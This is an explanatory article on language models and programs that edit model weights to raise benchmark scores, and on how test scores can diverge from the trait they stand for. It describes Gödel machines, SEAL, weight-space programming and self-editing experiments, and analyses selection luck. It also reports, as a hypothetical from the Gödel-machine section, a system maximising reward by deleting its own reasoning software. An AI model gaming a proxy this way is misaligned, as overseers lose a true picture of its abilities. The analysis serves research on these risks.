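# Tuning a system's own weights to raise a measured trait, and how the test score can part from the trait

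## Weights, traits and the tests that stand in for them

In machine learning, self-modification means that a trained system changes the numbers that determine its own behaviour. In the simplest arrangement, the system proposes a change to itself, and a surrounding program keeps the change if the new version scores higher on a set of questions and discards it otherwise. The cycle then repeats. Part of the appeal is that a system that gets better in general might also get better at improving itself, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

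Someone who sets up this cycle usually wants to raise a general ability, such as creativity, memory or intelligence, and uses a test score as a stand-in because no one can measure the ability directly. Repeated tuning can raise the score while the ability stays the same or falls.

### What training does to the weights

A language model is a neural network, a very long sequence of multiplications and additions that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, has about 800 million of them in 24 layers. A person can learn almost nothing by reading them one at a time, because the model's behaviour comes from all of them acting together. Changing very few of them can still have a large effect. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-WSP* that a version of this model differing from the original in only 16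 numbers solved 24.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while the original solved 7.0%.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, describe the weights as the network's program. Training writes that program, and in ordinary practice the program then stays fixed. The usual method is gradient descent. The weights start as random numbers, the network makes predictions on some examples, and a formula adds up its errors into one number, E. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the direction in which a small change would reduce E, and the procedure moves the weight a little that way:

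w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step a great many times.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a finished model with a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example contains text the model should produce, and each training step makes that text slightly more probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The system makes its own attempts, a rule gives each attempt a reward (say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one), and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version that discards the attempts with no reward and fine-tunes on the rest. Reinforcement learning is therefore already a way to raise a score, and anything the reward leaves out has no direct influence on the result.

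Here, an edit means any lasting change to the weights, whether made by training or by writing in new values directly. The editor is the system that proposes the edit.

### The propose-test-keep loop

The symbol θ stands for the complete list of a model's weights, θ′ for the list after an edit, and M(θ) for the score a model with weights θ gets on some test. The loop runs as follows.

1. The editor proposes an edit, and the program applies it to a copy of the model, which turns θ into θ′.
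2. The edited copy answers a batch of questions, and the program computes M(θ′).
3. If M(θ′) beats M(θ) by a margin fixed in advance, θ′ replaces θ. Otherwise the program deletes the copy.
4. The next proposal starts from whichever weights survived.

In self-modification, a model edits itself or a copy of itself. When the model uses its current weights both to answer questions and to propose edits, each kept edit changes how it does both. Ling and colleagues built a loop of this kind around Qwen3.5-0.8B. In one round, the model proposed an edit that raised its correct answers from 12 to 78 on one batch of 128 school mathematics problems and from 20 to 87 on another. The program kept the edit based on these counts alone, and the loop did not require an explanation of why the edit worked.

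### The trait and the score

Let T(θ) be the trait, meaning the ability that a model with weights θ really has across all the situations that a word like "memory" covers. The test score M(θ) is easy to compute, for instance as the share of 500 problems that the model solves. T(θ) has no such procedure and no agreed unit, and often one can sensibly ask only whether it went up or down. M is a proxy for T, a measurable quantity used in its place. The loop compares M(θ′) with M(θ), but the person running it wants to know how T(θ′) compares with T(θ).

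Creativity in a person usually means coming up with ideas that are both new and useful. Novelty alone is not enough, since a random string of words is new. The same two conditions apply to a language model, but novelty is harder to judge because an idea that looks new to a reader may be a near copy of something in the enormous amount of text the model was trained on. To measure a model's creativity, one has to ask it for stories or inventions and have a person or another model rate them.

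Human memory involves keeping what one has learned and recalling it when needed. A language model can draw on its context, the text currently in front of it, like an open book, or on its weights, which hold what it retained from training. Editing the weights most directly affects this second store. Zweiger and colleagues tested it by using a passage to update a model's weights, removing the passage, and asking questions about it. A correct answer is evidence that the weights retained some of the passage. Finding out how long that information will last and what it displaced requires further tests.

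Intelligence is the hardest of the three to define. In people it includes reasoning, quick learning and coping with unfamiliar problems, and psychologists infer it from performance across many different tasks. For a language model the nearest equivalent is solving problems unlike those in its training, ideally from a handful of examples. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is meant to test this with puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of grids. Zweiger and colleagues evaluated their method on eight ARC puzzles, which they chose because a small model could solve them with the right training settings. These puzzles are a reasonable way to compare methods of adapting a model, but a gain on them is weak evidence of a gain in intelligence.

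All three traits concern what would happen in a vast number of situations, most of which will never arise, so an examiner can test only a sample. Access to the weights does not remove this limit, because no known calculation turns the numbers in θ into a measure of creativity.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. If a league table ranks schools by how many pupils get at least a C, teachers have a reason to concentrate on the pupils at the border between D and C, and the number of Cs can rise with little change for anyone else. This can happen without cheating, and the same is true in a model, where a loop that keeps every edit that raises M will keep even those that leave T unchanged.

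### Three sets of questions

Researchers who tune against a test normally divide their questions into three sets. The tuning loop uses results on the practice questions to find edits and to decide which to keep. Researchers hide the validation questions from the editor and use them to choose among finished candidates. They run the held-out test once, after making all the choices. The three sets are roughly like a student's past papers, mock exam and final exam.

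The division matters because questions used to choose an edit no longer give an unbiased score for it. If a loop tries a hundred edits and keeps the best, that edit's practice score reflects both ability and luck with those questions. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a researcher picks the best of two dozen runs by validation score. After the edit described above, the model got 165 of 256 practice questions right, or 64%, and scored 61.0% on the full held-out test. A gap of that size could easily be chance, and most of the gain clearly appeared on questions that had played no part in the selection.

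Fresh questions guard against luck and memorised answers, but they do not help when a test measures the wrong thing, because the practice, validation and held-out sets usually come from the same source and share its gaps. Ling and colleagues, for example, drew their practice and validation questions from the training portions of public mathematics benchmarks, and their held-out questions from the standard test portions of the same benchmarks. A high final score on those tests is good evidence of skill at similar problems, but much weaker evidence of general reasoning ability.

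### How much of itself a system can change

Self-modifying systems differ in how much of the process they control. At the modest end, the system writes its own training data. In the method of Zweiger and colleagues, called SEAL, a model reads a passage and writes out statements that follow from it, and ordinary fine-tuning on those statements changes the weights. Their notation for this is θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE), where SE is the "self-edit" that the model wrote and SFT is supervised fine-tuning. The model chooses the text and gradient descent chooses the numbers. (In the puzzle experiments the model also chose some training settings, such as the learning rate.)

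A system can go further and write weight values itself. The model in *Self-WSP* picks a block of its own weights and an operation, such as scaling the block or setting it to zero, and the edit is applied without any training. A fixed outer loop, which the model does not control, holds the practice questions and selects which edits to keep.

A system can go further and run the search itself, controlling how edits are generated and perhaps how they are tested. The clearest recent cases change program code and leave the weights alone. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents, programs built around a language model, that can rewrite the procedure by which they propose modifications, and compares them with a version in which that procedure is fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places such systems at the end of a line of work that first required mathematical proof and later accepted empirical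 tests instead. Control over the search matters for the proxy problem because a system that has it may be able to alter the measurement as well as its answers. When a fixed program asks the questions and counts the answers, a model can raise its score only by answering differently.

### From proof to test

The idea is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician Irving John Good considered a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Because the argument starts from a machine that is better at everything, the question of how to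 check that its successor is an improvement hardly comes up.

In 1993 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, showed how a neural network could in principle rewrite itself. Every connection in his network has an address. Some output units pick out an address to read, and the weight stored there appears at a special input. Other output units pick out an address to change and supply the amount Δ, by the rule

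w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(distance between the weight's address and the chosen one)

where g is close to 1 when the addresses match and close to 0 otherwise. The network can reach all of its weights this way, including the ones that do the reading and changing. Further inputs show it its own errors. Schmidhuber called the paper a thought experiment, and conceded that the method was computationally expensive and prone to getting stuck at poor solutions. He also defined a useful change solely by the total error on the training sequences, so even here the network improved only in the sense that a measured number improved.

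Nearly thirty years later, Irie and colleagues built a practical successor. Gradient descent sets only its initial weights, and its weight matrix then changes itself as it reads a sequence of inputs. In an image-recognition experiment where the source of the images switched partway through, it correctly labelled 53.3% of the images after the switch, compared with 50.4% for a comparable network in which the part that changes the weights stayed fixed.

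A stricter standard came from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine, which takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a set of axioms and a program that searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, what the designers know of the environment, and a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all future rewards up to the end of the machine's life at time T_end:

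u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T_end) ]

The machine rewrites itself only after proving that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber derives from this that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and utility function.

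Relying on proof has two drawbacks. First, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof within a given system of axioms, so the machine must pass over real improvements that it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time must pass over many more. Second, even a perfect proof covers only the written objective u, which may differ from T. Schmidhuber points out that in some environments a machine gets the most reward by "becoming dumb". If reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. The proof would be sound and u would rise, but anything one might call intelligence would collapse.

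Present systems change themselves without first proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that without restrictive assumptions nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, a new testing tool for a coding agent may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. Proving that a change to the weights will help is at least as hard, because the proof would have to cover how hundreds of millions of interacting numbers behave on questions nobody has asked yet. In place of proof, their system edits a coding agent's code, keeping the underlying language model frozen, and tests each new version on a benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks. Its score on one benchmark rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Schmidhuber had earlier judged changes by their results too, using a "success-story algorithm"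 that undid self-modifications when measured reward did not show that they had helped.

Replacing a proof about u with a test adds a source of error, because a score on a few hundred questions is a noisy estimate and an edit can pass by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with a procedure that requires a statistical certificate for each change and divides a fixed error allowance across all the decisions it will ever make. If the tests' assumptions hold, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below a chosen limit. However, "improvement" here means improvement on a specified evaluation objective. If that objective is the score on a creativity test, the certificate covers only the score, M, and it remains an assumption that the trait, T, rose with it.

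Zhang and colleagues openly state a version of that assumption, that higher scores on coding benchmarks indicate better coding and hence a better ability to self-modify. They have a fair case, because a system that rewrites its own code is doing a coding task, so the test resembles the ability they want to measure. A test of story-writing or recall does not resemble the task of editing weights, and it samples only a small part of what people mean by creativity or memory.

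## How a system can change its own weights

To improve itself, a language model has to turn a goal, such as solving more mathematics problems, into new values for millions or billions of weights. It can write training data and be trained on it, or it can output the new weights directly. A program can also make random changes to the model and move towards the ones that score well, but the model then contributes only its answers. Researchers have tried all three methods on language models, and it is easy to overrate the results without keeping track of which steps the model did itself.

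### Writing the training data

For SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues took their passages from SQuAD, a public collection of passages with questions about them. The self-edit resembles a student's notes on the passage. To fine-tune on the passage and notes with fewer computing resources, the researchers train a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the effect of the large weight matrices without changing the matrices themselves.

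A model can go through this inner loop of writing and fine-tuning without any preparation. An outer loop teaches it to write better notes:

1. The current model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. The program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, which gives 250 adapted copies.
3. Each copy answers the questions about its passage.
4. For each passage, the self-edit that produced the largest improvement gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
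5. The program discards the adapted copies and fine-tunes the model to write the winning self-edits when it sees those passages.

If C is the passage, SE the self-edit and r its reward, the direction that raises the expected reward is approximately the average of

r · ∇ log p(SE | C)

where p(SE | C) is the probability that the model writes that self-edit and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Because r is either 0 or 1, only the winners count, which is why the last step can be ordinary fine-tuning. The formula is approximate because it ignores the fact that r depends on the weights too. Notes that help one version of the model may do nothing for the next, so the program scores every self-edit on the current weights and never reuses old rewards.

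Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. The original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without the passage. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, while adding notes the model wrote before the outer loop raised it to 39.7%. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%, and notes the model wrote after the outer loop gave 47.0%, a lead too small to mean much. The lead was wider when the researchers fine-tuned one model on 200 passages together and asked all 974 questions, with 43.8% for SEAL and 39.4% for GPT-4.1's notes. The outer loop partly taught the model to write in more detail. Asking for longer notes also raised the score, though the outer loop still raised it further.

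For the ARC puzzles, the self-edit is a set of training instructions. The model chooses how to make more examples from the few example grids, such as by rotating or flipping them, and sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The researchers trained the outer loop on 11 puzzles with a model of about one billion weights, then had it write five self-edits for each of the eight evaluation puzzles. Of these 40 attempts, 29 led to a correct answer (72.5%), compared with 20% before the outer loop and none when the model only saw the examples in its context. A configuration designed by people solved all eight puzzles, but the way the researchers chose the puzzles guaranteed this. They also note that earlier work used one configuration for every puzzle, so learning a fixed self-edit doesn't take many examples. The model may therefore have learned one good configuration rather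 than how to choose one for each puzzle.

SEAL is self-modification only in a limited sense, since gradient descent still computes the new weights and people supply the questions that determine the reward. Most text does not come with questions, which is a practical obstacle, though Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own. Each self-edit also takes 30 to 45 seconds to apply and score, and a long series of self-edits gradually erodes what the model learned from earlier passages. The headline figures all come from the group that invented the method.

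### Writing the numbers directly

On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post in which one language model rewrites the weights of another. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited Qwen3.5-0.8B without any gradient descent. Astra could read and change the weights in a Python environment, and it had up to 50 rounds of running the model to see how Qwen behaved. It also had practice problems from the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks.

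According to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 85 of the target's first 96 answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) because the model kept repeating itself. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that layers 15 and 19 were writing, and changed 131,072 weights in those layers, or 0.016% of the total. The score on MATH-500, a set of 500 hard mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

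A direction here is a pattern in the numbers that pass from layer to layer. As a model processes a token, each layer adds something to a list of numbers, the hidden state, and the next layer reads the result. One can write a pattern across that list as a vector u of length 1, and a given hidden state contains more or less of it. If looping answers contain much more of u than answers that finish, weakening u might stop the loops. Let W be a matrix through which a layer writes its output. The edit

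W ← W − α u uᵀ W

removes a fraction α of whatever W writes along u. A two-by-two example shows how. Take α = 0.5, u = (0.6, 0.8) and

W = [3, 4; 4, −3]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying gives uᵀW = (5, 0), so u uᵀ W = [3, 0; 4, 0], and subtracting half of that leaves

W = [1.5, 4; 2, −3].

For the input (1, 1), the old matrix gives the output (7, 1) and the new one gives (5.5, −1). The edit halves the part of the output along u, from 0.6 · 7 + 0.8 · 1 = 5 to 0.6 · 5.5 − 0.8 · 1 = 2.5. The part at right angles to u, along (0.8, −0.6), stays at 5. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change because every row of the difference between the two matrices is a multiple of a single row, here (5, 0). In a real model W has millions of entries, but u and α still determine the whole edit.

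Such an edit can help only if the model has a fault of this kind. Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and Astra raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) reports their explanation that ordinary slips in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local problem that an edit could remove. The large gain on Qwen therefore came mainly from letting the model finish its answers.

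A far stronger model did the editing, so this is not yet self-modification, but it has the best outside support of any result in this area. *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, on the Czech site Root.cz, notes that the researchers released complete logs, including the prompts, the code Astra ran and the edited networks. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) then repeated the experiment in Shanghai with the same editor and the same small model. Three separate searches raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. Large gains are therefore reproducible, but one search can do far worse than another.

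The best of the three edits changed only 1,023 numbers, in a single column of a matrix in layer 23. The search that gained 5 points made a rank-one change to more than a million numbers in the same matrix, and the third search changed nearly two million. None of these edits is in layers 15 or 19, where Astra located the fault in the original experiment. Even if those layers contain a cause of the looping, edits elsewhere can still raise the score. Hu and colleagues also ran searches on other benchmarks and on a model with nine billion weights. In 6 of their 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm that any edit was better.

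### A model that edits itself

Takehi and colleagues left the case of a model editing its own weights to future work. Less than three weeks later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported such experiments in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, using Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights.

At the start of a session, the model receives its own graded answers to 256 practice maths problems and a count of how many ran out of tokens. On each turn it writes a few sentences of reasoning and takes one action. It can run Python code that reads its weights or saves new values, answer practice problems with or without the current edit, or read its hidden states on chosen texts. It may run the network at most 20 times and execute code at most 200 times. The environment blocks gradients and optimisers. It also blocks changes to the input embedding and the output layer, which convert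 tokens to numbers and back, and to the final normalisation before the output. The model can't multiply a whole matrix by a constant either, because that would act like changing the randomness of its answers. The edit applies only to the runs that the model requests, so the model reasons with its original weights throughout the session. At the end, it either submits its edit or withdraws it.

The instructions supplied a good part of the method, although Fan and colleagues describe the model as working "by its own reasoning". The model was told to look at its unfinished answers first, find the components behind the failure, test changes at several strengths, and keep only those that helped on problems it had not used to choose them. The toolkit included a function that finds the direction between the averages of two groups and another that computes W − α u uᵀ W. The model chose the layer,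 the examples and the strength.

The main tool for judging an edit is a paired test, in which the edited and unedited models answer the same m problems with the same random seeds. For problem i, let dᵢ be the share of answers the edited model gets right minus the share the unedited model gets right. If each answers a problem three times and the edited model is right twice and the other once, dᵢ is 1/3. The estimated effect is the average

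δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

and its standard error is √( Σ(dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) ). Pairing removes the luck of drawing easier problems for one model than for the other. Some randomness remains, because even the same weights with the same seed do not always reproduce an answer exactly, so a single answer that flips from wrong to right is no evidence about the edit.

#### Results at four sizes

The 2B model made no edit. Nine in ten of its code runs failed, and at one point it described itself as a text model without weights that it could edit. The 4B model ran 17 paired tests. In every one, the unedited version solved 40 to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model kept adding changes, to as many as 240 weight tensors (matrices or vectors of weights), before withdrawing them all at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, where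 its accuracy could not fall. The edit it submitted reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to 0.0%.

The 27B model withdrew its edit in its first session. In a second session, answers were capped at 4,096 tokens to make each test faster. The model compared 20 finished answers with 20 unfinished ones, found the direction between them at layer 8, and removed 5% of it with the rank-one formula. Fan and colleagues then evaluated the edit on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. An edit with no effect would produce a gain that large about 4% of the time.

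The paper concludes from these sessions that the ability to rewrite oneself "emerges with scale", but the evidence is thin. Each of the smaller models had one complete session on its own weights. At the 16,384-token limit that all four sizes shared, no model improved itself, including the 27B model, and only the 27B model got a session with the shorter limit. The 0.8B model that edits itself in the loop of Ling and colleagues is another reason for doubt, although that loop leaves the model much less to do. The size a model needs probably depends a good deal on how much of the work its tools do.

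#### Adding an outside check

Fan and colleagues ran eight more sessions with the 27B model under new rules. They set aside 300 practice problems for validation, which the model could not read or use during the session. After the model settled on an edit, the surrounding program tested it once on 256 of these problems and reported the result. The model then chose whether to submit the edit. It withdrew in five of the eight sessions, and in three of those it had no edit to test.

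| Session | Edit | Outside check, points (standard error) | Change on held-out problems, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 (1.2) | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Five times the component along a measured direction subtracted in layer 63 | +6.6 (1.5) | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | none | withdrawn |
| 5 | Decay setting raised in layer 62 | +0.2 (1.2) | withdrawn |
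| 6 | Decay setting lowered in 9 layers | +0.2 (1.2) | withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 (1.2) | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

The paper's main result is a gain of 6.6 points in session 8. This was the best of eight sessions, but the interval around the gain is too far from zero for that selection to explain it. The edit simply raises the time-step bias in the linear-attention layers, which carry a running summary of the text. By the model's own account, this makes old material fade from the summary faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

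The outside check was useful but coarse. It gave the same reading, +2.5, for an edit whose gain turned out to be about half a point and for one whose gain was 6.6. Its standard error was 1.2, so the true value could fall within a wide range, and the check used the shorter token limit. The check may not explain the whole improvement from +1.1 to +6.6, because the researchers changed other rules at the same time. For example, they let the model compare up to four edits in one run and told it to test the parts of an edit separately.

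Fan and colleagues also write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. It rose because the three submitted edits happened to come in ascending order of accuracy, as three unrelated results would one time in six. The edits did not build on one another, since every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before it. No edited model in these sessions went on to edit itself, which recursive self-improvement requires.

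#### Repairing a damaged copy

A model may fail to improve itself because it edits poorly or because no small edit to its weights would help. To separate these possibilities, Fan and colleagues introduced a fault into a copy of the 27B model. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise, after which the copy solved no problems. The undamaged model then tried to repair it. This editor was told that some values were corrupt but not which ones, and it could read only the damaged copy's weights.

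After several wrong guesses, the model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others. The model wrote a rule that capped weights at 15 times the median, and applied it to the damaged matrix and, needlessly, to 19 others. The copy then solved 33.0% of 200 held-out problems, compared with 58.5% for the original model. Applying the rule to the damaged matrix alone would have raised the copy's score to 55.0%. The repair also raised the copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on text. In parallel sessions, the three smaller models did not raise their own damaged copies' scores above zero.

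The model found a real fault and fixed most of it. But the fault was about as obvious as a fault in a weight matrix can be, because noise less than a third as strong had barely changed accuracy. No other group has yet repeated these sessions or those on the model's own weights.

### Whether the editor has to be a language model

Without any understanding of the model, a short program can compute the ratio of the largest weight to the typical one in every matrix and cut down the extreme values. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) builds a general method on this observation. Its program measures each matrix for extreme values and compares hidden states from good and bad runs. Fixed thresholds then select one of four operations: cutting down outliers, weakening a direction, readjusting the scale of internal signals, or solving directly for a better layer with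 a least-squares formula. The program tests the edit and either keeps it or rolls it back. For Qwen3.5, the third operation adjusts the time-step bias, the setting responsible for the 6.6-point gain. The first three operations cover the main successful edits that the 27B model found.

Yao reports that the fixed program succeeded 83.3% of the time on a test of choosing the right operation for an unknown problem, compared with 33.3% for a 27B language model with the same tools. For reasoning models that think too long, Yao uses eight practice answers to calculate a change to the part of the output layer that controls when reasoning ends. With this change, a model with eight billion parameters scored 84.2% on a programming test under a tight token limit, 14.6 points more than when a program cut its reasoning short. That score is higher than the method typically achieves. When Yao repeated the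 calculation with five different sets of practice answers, only three produced an edit that passed the method's own test, and those three averaged 75.4%.

The argument is convincing for the repair task and the simplest edits, but weaker as a general claim that the language model adds nothing. Yao's paper cites the earlier one by Fan and colleagues, so whoever chose the operations already knew which kinds of edit had worked. Somebody also had to set the thresholds. And the programming result depends on changing the output layer, which Fan and colleagues had put off limits, so the two methods were not tested under the same rules. A fixed program can apply a known remedy more reliably than a language model can, but it can't devise one that isn't on its list.

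Yao also proves a limit that applies to an edit from either source. If an edit changes a single linear layer and nothing before it, that layer can only recombine the features that earlier layers compute. When the right answer depends on something absent from those features, no choice of weights in that layer will produce it. This fits the failure on Gemma and may explain why small edits have so far been better at removing obstacles than at adding skills.

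### Search by random change

Evolution strategies dispense with diagnosis altogether. The method needs the current weights θ and a score M, and each round works as follows.

1. The program makes n copies of the model and adds random noise to the weights of each: θᵢ = θ + σεᵢ. Here εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the disturbance.
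2. Each copy takes the test and gets a score M(θᵢ).
3. The program moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + η · (1/(nσ)) · Σ M(θᵢ) εᵢ

where η is again the size of the step. Suppose there is one weight and two copies, with σ = 0.1. The copy with ε = +1 scores 0.54 and the copy with ε = −1 scores 0.50. The sum is 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04, and dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 0.2, so with η = 0.5 the weight goes up by 0.1. The result 0.2 is just the slope of the score between the two points. With many weights and many copies, the formula estimates the slope in every dimension at once, for a version of the score that averages over small random disturbances.

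This procedure blends all the copies, whereas the keep-or-discard loop picks a winner. Even a bad copy helps, because it shows which direction to avoid. The only requirement for M is that a program can compute it. Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, but evolution strategies can work directly on the number of correct answers or a judge's rating of a story. Almost any test, even a poor one, is therefore easy to tune against.

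Random changes are less efficient in models with many weights. In a model with d weights, a random change has on average only 1/d of its squared length along any particular direction, so with 800 million weights nearly all of the change is irrelevant to whatever needs fixing. Yao gives this as the reason for choosing directions from measurements of the model instead of at random. Qiu and colleagues have nonetheless applied evolution strategies to large language models, in work for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

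Evolution strategies are the least like self-modification of any method here, because the model neither proposes the changes nor has any information about them, but they are an important baseline. Yao objects that the first demonstrations of weight editing by language models included no systematic comparison with evolution strategies or similar methods using the same amount of compute. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of a gain comes from the model's reasoning about itself and how much from trying a couple of dozen changes against a decent test. The edit in session 8 added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. A program given that setting could have found the number by trying a handful of values, so the model's contribution, if any, was identifying which setting to change.

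## How a keep-or-discard test lets lucky edits through

An edit can pass a test by luck. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring of many edits tends to pick the luckiest, so a useless edit can look like a clear improvement.

### The best of twelve useless edits

Suppose a model can answer exactly half of all possible questions, and an editor proposes 12 edits that don't change this. Each edited copy answers its own random batch of 64 questions. The typical size of the luck in one score is the standard error,

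√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 · 0.5/64) = 0.0625

or 6.25 percentage points, where p is the true accuracy and n the number of questions. A copy chosen in advance scores 50% on average. The highest of 12 draws from a bell curve, however, lies on average 1.63 standard errors above the middle, so the best copy scores about 60%. Anyone who knows that the original model scores 50% will see a gain of about 10 points that doesn't exist.

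The size of this illusion, in percentage points, depends on how many questions and edits there are:

| Questions per edit | Standard error | Best of 12 edits | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 20.3 |
| 256 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

Four times as many questions halve the illusion. Extra edits increase it slowly, but an automated loop can try a great many.

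In practice the original model's true accuracy is unknown, so the loop has to measure it too. If the loop scores the original and the edited copy on different batches, both scores contain luck. The standard error of the difference is then 8.8 points, and the best of 12 useless edits appears to gain about 14 points. A paired test, which gives both models the same questions, can reduce this error. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share q of the n questions, the standard error for a useless edit is √(q/n). With q at 10% and 64 questions, this is 4.0 points, and the best of 12 separate comparisons appears to gain 6.4 points. The benefit depends on the model giving stable answers. If every answer is a coin flip, q is 50% and pairing doesn't reduce the standard error.

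Harmful edits get through too. With 64 questions and a known baseline, an edit that lowers the true score by 3 points still beats the baseline about 32% of the time. With 1,024 questions, this falls to about 3%.

How much of a winner's gain is real depends on how much the edits truly differ from one another. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true effects and σ the standard error of the test. If true effects and luck both follow bell curves centred on zero, then on average

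true gain = observed gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ at 3 points and a 64-question test, the highest-scoring of 12 edits appears to gain 11.3 points but really gains 2.1. With 1,024 questions, it appears to gain 5.5 points and really gains 4.3, so the longer test produces a better model even though the measured gain is smaller.

Hu and colleagues measured how much Qwen3.5-0.8B improved when GPT-6 Astra edited its weights. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the largest gain on practice questions was 43.8 points, and most of it carried over to held-out questions, where the gain was 36.7. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the largest practice gain was 7.9 points, but the held-out gain was only 0.9. Astra kept the original weights for MMLU-Pro.

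### A small model that edits itself

Ling and colleagues provide the most detailed record of what a keep-or-discard rule lets through when a model edits its own weights. To propose an edit in their loop, Qwen3.5-0.8B picks one or two tensors from a list of 318 and receives summary statistics and up to 64 values from each. It also sees some of its recent answers to practice questions, then chooses from seven operations.

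The surrounding program tests each edit on two batches of practice questions. It keeps the edit if the edited model does no worse on either batch and gains enough right answers on the two together. Ling and colleagues ran the loop with two interfaces:

| | Shuffled interface | Ordered interface |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the tensor list | random | by layer |
| Questions per batch | 32 | 128 |
| Extra right answers needed | 1 | 3 |
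| Edits tested per round | 4, then 6, then 12 | 8 |

The shuffled rule is easy to pass by luck. Consider an edit that changes individual answers at random but leaves accuracy the same. If it ties with the original on a batch 20% of the time, it does at least as well 60% of the time, and at least as well on both batches 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases it ties on both and so does not improve on the original, which leaves a 32% chance of passing. This chance stays close to a third for any tie rate between 15% and 50%. A round that tests up to 12 such edits will probably keep at least one.

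The best results came from the ordered interface. Ling and colleagues ran it 24 times on each of two benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). They took the three runs with the largest gains on validation questions and tested each resulting model once on the full held-out test. The first of these raised GSM8K accuracy from 11.8% to 61.0%, a rise far too large to be luck. On MATH-500, the highest of the three scores was 24.7%, up from 7.0% for the original model.

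These figures describe the best runs out of 24, so someone who uses the method once should expect less. The researchers also tested six runs per benchmark that they had picked by a fixed rule before the search began. These runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 points on MATH-500. The average is a poor guide to a single run on GSM8K, because 11 of the 24 runs gained more than 23 points on the validation questions and the other 13 gained less than 10.

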